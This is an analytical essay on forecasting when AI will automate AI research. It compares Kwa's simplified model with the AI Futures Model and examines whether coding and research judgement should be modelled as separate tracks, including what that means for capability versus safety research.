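| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| C × S | Effective compute | Calculated |
| f | Share of research tasks AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
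| α, ζ | Returns to labour and to compute | Sum of 0.8 to 1, with labour's share 12% to 35% |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which f is 50% (Kwa's E_hac) | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| σ | Logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | An S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 |

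People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If L is total human labour and f is the fraction of tasks AI can do, labour per remaining task is L/(1 − f). Each remaining task gets twice as much labour as it would without AI if f is 50%, and 100 times as much if f is 99%. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks so quickly that they never delay research.

In terms of odds, the second equation becomes f/(1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v. Going from 40% automation to 99% raises the odds from 0.67 to 99, or about 150-fold. If 1/v is 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, this takes about 1.5 million times as much effective compute (150^2.85). At January 2026 growth rates, effective compute increases 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so this would take between five and six years. In the full simulation, automation speeds up the growth in effective compute, while slower growth in compute and harder research slow it down.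 The median date for 99% automation in the simulation is 2032.

The parameter v captures all the unevenness between tasks and plays the same role as the gap in Davidson's model. If some research tasks are far harder for AI than others, v is low and automation spreads slowly. Kwa's range for v implies that going from automating 20% of AI research to automating 99% takes between 8,000 and 80 billion times as much effective compute. Davidson's best guess of 10,000 times, for going from 20% to 100% of all cognitive work, is near the bottom of that range. Kwa says the two main uncertainties in forecasting when AI will automate research are this conversion from effective compute to automation of real tasks and the measurement of algorithmic progress.

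Kwa leaves out research taste partly because early taste is continuous with the planning that coding requires. A programmer deciding how to structure a project, for example, already uses some of it. Kwa also argues that the more advanced taste that might make AI research far more productive matters mainly after the period the model covers. Kwa therefore uses the model to predict when AI will automate research, and leaves the speed of progress afterwards to other models.

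Kwa also wanted fewer assumptions that nobody can check. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that time horizons were defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

The simplified model reaches the same main conclusions. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though AI in them never automates every task or gains superhuman research taste. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

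This is good evidence that the details of the larger model matter less than they seem to. But it can't show that one number is enough, because a single number drives both models. It also isn't clear that leaving out taste is conservative, as Kwa intends. Leaving it out is conservative if exceptional taste would make research faster. But f covers all AI research, including decisions about what to study. If those decisions made up a fifth of the work and AI couldn't take them over, f would stop at 80% and research labour on each remaining task could never rise more than fivefold.

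Kwa's argument about continuity depends on the evidence about research judgement. Deciding how to organise a program and deciding which small experiment to run first are probably similar skills, but the models' poor results on TASTE suggest that the similarity is limited.

### New ways to calibrate the model

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts changed little in August. In November the project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

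The August update, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, matters most for the capability variable because it changed how they calibrate the model. The AI Futures Project had relied on time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, but it was never clear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The update added two other measures, coding uplift and company revenue.

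The simplest version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1, the speed gained over working without AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

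The starting point is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic staff put uplift at 1.25 for a model released in September 2025 and 4 for one used internally from February 2026. A METR study found uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its participants were less likely than average to benefit. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would add nearly two years to the extrapolation.

Even so, unlike time horizons, uplift reflects the time people spend repairing code that passed its tests, so some hard-to-verify parts of programming affect the forecast. Revenue covers more kinds of work, because customers also pay for writing, analysis and advice. It had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute is set aside for customers.

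The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, their agreement provides little support for using one number. All three estimate when AI will automate coding and extrapolate trends from a period when developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. None measures research taste, which determines much of what happens after coding is automated.

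The model's capability variable also changed, and its website now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute. The AI Futures Project explained that defining effective compute requires some measure of capability, and added that training compute as a single scalar "seems increasingly fraught".

Even with the new display, the model still uses a single variable, effective compute, to drive both coding and taste. It calculates the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, set to match the August 2026 value of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. If effective compute were growing tenfold a year, for example, a reading of 176 would mean ten times as much effective compute as in August. A 15-point gain made mostly in mathematics would therefore raise the model's estimate of research taste as much as a general 15-point improvement would.

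The modellers recognised some of the model's omissions. Lifland noted that it assumes progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, at least where synthetic data is a poor substitute. Differences in data can make progress uneven, because developers can generate checkable programming problems in bulk but have no comparable source of good research decisions. Halstead observed that the model's inputs don't properly account for a possible backlog of gains from pretraining, which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

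### Revised estimates of taste

Claude Opus 5's strong result in P-Zero's evaluation also changed the estimates for taste. Lifland raised both the slope and the value of top human taste. Halstead, setting parameters for the first time, chose even higher values. Kokotajlo's slope was already higher than theirs and stayed the same.

Even differences this small can determine whether better taste makes progress accelerate. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that Lifland's earlier values produced the original factor of 1.2, with everything else in the model held fixed.

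| Estimate | Slope | Value of top taste relative to median | Length of each doubling relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, earlier | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.20 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.06 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

With Lifland's values, successive doublings of research productivity still take longer. With Halstead's and Kokotajlo's, they get shorter, so progress would accelerate even without more compute or coding labour. (The modellers also differ on other parameters, so these are not their actual forecasts.)

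A slope estimated from P-Zero's tasks may be right for choosing experiments that produce a score. The takeoff model applies it to all research taste, including judgements about which questions are worth asking. AI models did poorly on those judgements in TASTE and in the open-ended research projects. If the two kinds of taste improve at different speeds, the revision made the takeoff model more accurate for choosing experiments and possibly less accurate for choosing questions.

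Halstead also concluded from P-Zero's result that if human-level research taste is closer than expected, human-level coding ability probably is too. That inference is sound if one general ability underlies both skills. If developers improved taste by training on records of past experiments, the result would be much weaker evidence about coding.

### When a slower ability becomes the bottleneck

Halstead also raised the opposite possibility, that what he called "epistemics and alignment" could hold back even the automation of coding. A model may write code quickly but be unreliable about whether its results are correct or whether it has done what the programmer wanted, so people have to spend time checking. These problems have presumably reduced uplift already, so the measured trend should reflect them. But Halstead pointed out that the trend may slow if reliability and technical skill are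 complements and reliability can't improve as quickly.

Suppose programmers spend three quarters of their time writing code and one quarter checking it, and AI speeds up only the writing. When writing becomes twice as fast, overall uplift is 1.6. At four times as fast it is 2.3, so uplift minus 1 has slightly more than doubled, and a forecaster would see exponential growth. But at eight times as fast, uplift is only 2.9, and it can never exceed 4 however fast the writing gets. An Automated Coder with an uplift of 20 would be impossible until AI also improved at checking.

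Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% after weighing this possibility against several others, some of which pointed to faster progress. Halstead made this adjustment by judgement, outside the model. The model could represent the bottleneck only by changing the curve that relates effective compute to coding automation, and two years of uplift data might fit the old and new curves equally well.

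## What separate tracks would change

The bottleneck that Halstead described in programming could appear in AI research as a whole. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time on verifiable work, such as writing and testing code, and 40% on hard-to-verify work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments. AI can do 90% of the verifiable work but only 20% of the rest. (All four percentages are illustrative.)

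If AI does its share in negligible time, people still have to do a tenth of the verifiable work (6% of the original total) and four fifths of the hard-to-verify work (32%). With 38% of the work left, the same researchers finish 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as fast. A forecaster who measured only verifiable work and applied the result to all research would think 10% was left and predict a tenfold speed-up.

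Automating the rest of the verifiable work would raise the speed-up only to 3.1, because the 32% of work that is hard to verify and not yet automated would remain. Raising the automated share of hard-to-verify work from 20% to 35% would raise the speed-up by the same amount.

These figures describe labour. Progress also depends on compute for experiments, which AI labour doesn't supply. Kwa's equations raise the labour speed-up to the power α, and the middle of Kwa's range for α is about 0.2. At that value, algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast with a tenfold labour speed-up and 1.2 times as fast with a 2.6-fold one. The forecaster has therefore overestimated the labour speed-up almost fourfold but the rate of progress by only about 30%.

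### Starting levels and slopes

The error can grow over time. In Kwa's model, the odds that AI can do a task rise with effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and 1/v is 2.1, the odds multiply by about 3.4 each year. The table shows how long three kinds of work would take to reach a given level of automation, ignoring any speedup in progress from automation itself.

| Share automated | Starts at 50% | Starts at 20%, same slope | Starts at 20%, half the slope |
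|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 years | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 99% | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |

A lower starting level alone causes a fixed delay. Work that starts at 20% with the same slope stays 1.1 years behind. If it also has half the slope, the delay grows from 2.3 years at 50% automation to 4.1 at 90% and 6 at 99%.

Halving the slope gives a 1/v of 4.2, which is the top of Kwa's range, so it is not an extreme assumption. According to the note in which METR published the model, David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, the two values in the table. But each of Kwa's simulations applies one value to all research, so none combines fast automation of coding with slow automation of judgement.

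Applying these slopes to the original example gives very different forecasts.

| How the forecaster models automation | Labour speed-up now | After 1 year | After 3 years | Time until AI does 99% of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number, measured on verifiable work | 10 | 32 | 350 | 2.0 years |
| One number, measured on all research | 2.6 | 6.5 | 65 | 3.4 years |
| Two starting levels, same slope | 2.6 | 4.2 | 26 | 4.2 years |
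| Two starting levels, half the slope for hard-to-verify work | 2.6 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 8.3 years |

When the speed-up is measured across all research, models with and without separate tracks both give the correct figure for today, but their forecasts for three years later differ tenfold. An accurate measurement of the current speed-up therefore can't show which model to use. The forecaster needs to know how quickly each kind of work is changing.

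### Four designs and the data they need

A modeller could allow for these differences in several ways.

| Design | Assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| One number | All research follows the same automation curve | Automation of research as a whole, and its trend |
| One number with an offset for each domain | Some work lags by a fixed amount | The current level in each domain |
| One number with a slope for each domain | Some work also improves more slowly | The level in each domain at several dates |
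| Separate variables driven by separate inputs | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and data affect each ability differently | Experiments that vary one input at a time and test both kinds of work |

Modellers can already estimate rough offsets. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). It split tasks whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times, and it took particular care with tasks that involve taste. The ratings are subjective, and a 3, which means AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, is hard to convert into a percentage. A modeller would also need to know how much of researchers' time each task takes.

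Estimating a slope requires repeated measurements. Kwa suggests running several uplift studies over time, giving older models the jobs people now give to newer ones, or counting how many things AI automates each year. Researchers could do any of these separately for coding and judgement. But Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model against the past, because there was so little automation before 2025.

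Companies hold the most useful records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That rise took five months, but would have taken 2.9 years at the faster slope used above. Some of the increase may come from staff handing over work that models could already do, and the figure doesn't separate coding from judgement. If Anthropic reported the two separately, outsiders could begin to estimate a slope for each.

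Researchers have begun work on separate inputs for verifiable tasks. In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that a lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score for a given amount of reinforcement learning. By combining their formula for the score with an existing one for pretraining loss, they could estimate the results of untried training recipes. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits its formulas on small and medium training runs and checks the predictions at ten times the compute. That is a useful test, but takeoff models extrapolate over factors of thousands or more.

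Even the basic return on reinforcement learning is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses an estimate by Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model only as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute while it works. Epoch AI considers the data behind such estimates thin. There is no comparable formula for hard-to-verify research work.

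Separate inputs would matter most when developers change how they train models. In the earlier example with two inputs, hard-to-verify ability improves half as fast as verifiable ability if reinforcement learning grows 46-fold for every tenfold rise in pretraining. If the developer later relies on pretraining alone, both abilities improve at the same rate. If that switch came after two years and verifiable ability kept its pace, hard-to-verify work would go from 20% to 90% automated in 3.9 years. A model that assumes hard-to-verify ability always improves half as fast would still predict 5.9 years.

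### Published models with several kinds of task

No published takeoff model appears to divide research labour by how easily people can check it. The closest model to the design with separate inputs comes from economics. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives every task its own stock of data. Doing a task produces data, which makes machines more productive at that task and at similar ones. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people.

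If data flows freely within a small core of tasks but little of it reaches other tasks, machines take over the core quickly while people go on doing most other work. How much later the other tasks are automated depends on how strongly the core tasks reinforce one another and how slowly data spreads beyond them. Mathematics and code look rather like such a core, and research judgement seems to fall outside it, because training gains carried over only weakly to distant fields. But the model describes a whole economy, and nobody has estimated its spillovers for AI research.

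Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains of spillovers connect all the tasks, automation is eventually complete. But unless the stock of machines grows, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share were proportional to 1/time, for example, going from 10% to 5% would take twice as long as going from 20% to 10%. Kwa's curve implies much faster automation of the last few tasks, because once AI does most of the work, the human share falls by about the same factor every year.

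*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research by field and lets progress in one field help the others. In a simple simulation with all software research but only 5% of other research automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. However, the simulation starts with software research fully automated, so it can't show whether the hard-to-verify part of that research would prevent full automation.

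Chan and colleagues treat this result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. In the example above, hard-to-verify work starts as a severe bottleneck in both two-level forecasts, but with equal slopes, labour is still 26 times as fast after three years. The "quickly enough" condition has to hold for the slowest kind of work, which is also the kind with the least data.

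### Replacing judgement with more experiments

So far we have assumed that researchers need both kinds of work in fixed proportions. But a team that can get plenty of programming done might manage with less judgement. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. It is 0 if one kind of work can't replace the other at all, and it rises as replacement gets easier.

In the example, AI makes people 10 times as productive at verifiable work and 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as productive at hard-to-verify work. If they divide their time as well as possible, the overall speed-up is

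(0.6 × 10^(ε − 1) + 0.4 × 1.25^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

| Elasticity | Speed-up now | Speed-up if AI did all verifiable work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1/3 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 4.4 | Unlimited |

The AI Futures Model uses an elasticity of one third between different coding tasks. Nobody has measured the elasticity between coding and research judgement. This second elasticity matters more as verifiable work takes less time, because it determines whether the speed-up has a limit and how high that limit is.

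Running more experiments is the most direct way to replace judgement. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in twenty of a model's. The model then needs four times as many experiments to get the same number of successes. If it can program them itself and run them on tiny networks, the extra cost may be trivial. If every idea needs a large training run, no company could afford to work this way.

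Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers an extreme case in which AI does easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than today at anything else. He thinks AI research would still accelerate massively, perhaps through small experiments, and probably in a very different way from how it progresses now. If AI were merely very good at easily checked software tasks, he expects that research would speed up moderately and that companies would then soon hit another bottleneck.

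The usefulness of small experiments depends on whether their results hold at full scale, which Chan and colleagues consider unresolved. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones, and more research could improve the methods. For example, the scaling study that tested its predictions at ten times the compute also used its formulas to choose the settings for a run at 100 times. That choice would otherwise have needed an experienced researcher or a lot of trial and error.

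If AI finds another route, a list of what human researchers do today will be a poor guide to the remaining bottlenecks. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own task list. The 40% in the example would shrink because that work was no longer needed, even if AI never learned to do it.

### Reasons to keep one number

A second track requires more guesses. Kwa's model has eight parameters, and a track for hard-to-verify work would add at least four: its share of research, its starting level, its slope and the elasticity of substitution. There are rough data for the starting level and almost none for the other three. Even if the model's structure is right, bad guesses for these four parameters can easily make its forecasts worse than a simpler model's.

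One number can also approximate two tracks for a while. In the half-slope example, total automation over the first three years is almost indistinguishable from a single curve with 1/v of 6.5. A forecaster who fitted the slope to all research would get nearly the right speed-ups without knowing about the two kinds of work. The fit would eventually fail, predicting 99% automation after about ten years when the two-track model reaches it in eight, but most forecasts in this field are revised sooner than that. However, 6.5 is far above Kwa's upper limit of 4.2, so the forecaster would need a trend in total automation good enough to outweigh the prior.

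Progress in different abilities may also be linked more closely than the example allows. Benchmark scores mostly rise together, and companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. In the example, people already spend 84% of their remaining research time on hard-to-verify work, and developers can train models on the records of their decisions. Similarly, Farboodi and colleagues find that when tasks in their model economy are strong complements, more effort goes into those with little data, which produces the data needed to automate them. AI research is also a favourable case, since it is mostly digital and, as Chan and colleagues point out, has many clear measures of success.

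### Reasons to separate the tracks

The main reason to use separate tracks is that a single number can keep rising after the abilities that limit research have stopped improving. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a narrow measure of capability can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%, even though the gain in accuracy is finite. Ord thinks effective compute might behave similarly. Even with unlimited compute, current methods might not produce a system that does well on tasks where no algorithm can rate its output, and performance on those tasks could plateau. A takeoff model that used effective compute to measure every ability would predict explosive progress even in the abilities that had plateaued.

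The training mix may also be shifting back towards pretraining. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, so forecasters who estimated how fast judgement improves from the years when labs focused on reasoning training may already have a rate that is too low.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning also run on different timetables. Ord argues that the length of each feedback loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps build, strongly affects how explosive progress can be. He suggests that governments might require companies to report this time, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A large training run can take three months or more, while a company can improve an existing model with further post-training much more often. In a fast takeoff, verifiable skills might therefore go through several rounds of improvement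 before a new pretrained model improved judgement. A takeoff model with one capability variable cannot represent this difference.

Separate tracks have their own weakness because work can move between them, as the replication task described earlier did once models could produce partial solutions. Suppose researchers find good checks for a quarter of the hard-to-verify work in the example, and AI then automates 90% of that quarter. The speed-up rises from 2.6 to 3.2, slightly more than if AI had automated all the work that was verifiable to begin with. A model with fixed shares would leave this out, so the size of each track would have to be a variable too.

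### Capability research and safety research

A model with one number for research automation implies that AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. That is unlikely if a smaller share of safety research is verifiable. Suppose the share is only 30%, with the same levels of automation as before. The labour speed-up is then 1.7 instead of 2.6, and completely automating the verifiable part would raise it only to 1.8.

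*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to estimate how much AI could speed up safety research compared with capability research. It rates five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect the speedup, then takes a weighted average. Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Alignment theory, the study of how to give AI systems the right goals, scores lowest at 4.04, mainly because it is so hard to tell whether anyone is making progress.

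Ease of checking accounts for nearly all of the gap. The capability areas average 7.5 on quality of feedback, and the safety areas average 3.4. Without that factor, the overall averages would be 6.0 and 5.9. The need for compute narrows the gap, because extra labour helps less in areas where experiments need a lot of it. For this reason, research on pretraining algorithms scores below both AI control (keeping untrusted models from doing harm) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The ratings combine one person's judgement after about a week's work with estimates from three language models, so the direction of the gap is more credible than its size.

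A commenter objected that the advantage of capability research may not last. Improving a model's capability requires measuring it, and measurement gets slower as models improve. If a model can already do most tasks that take a week, researchers testing a new training method have to set it longer tasks and wait for the results, or rely on a faster proxy. Many areas of safety research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. In that case, some capability research would become harder to verify just as AI became good enough to do it.
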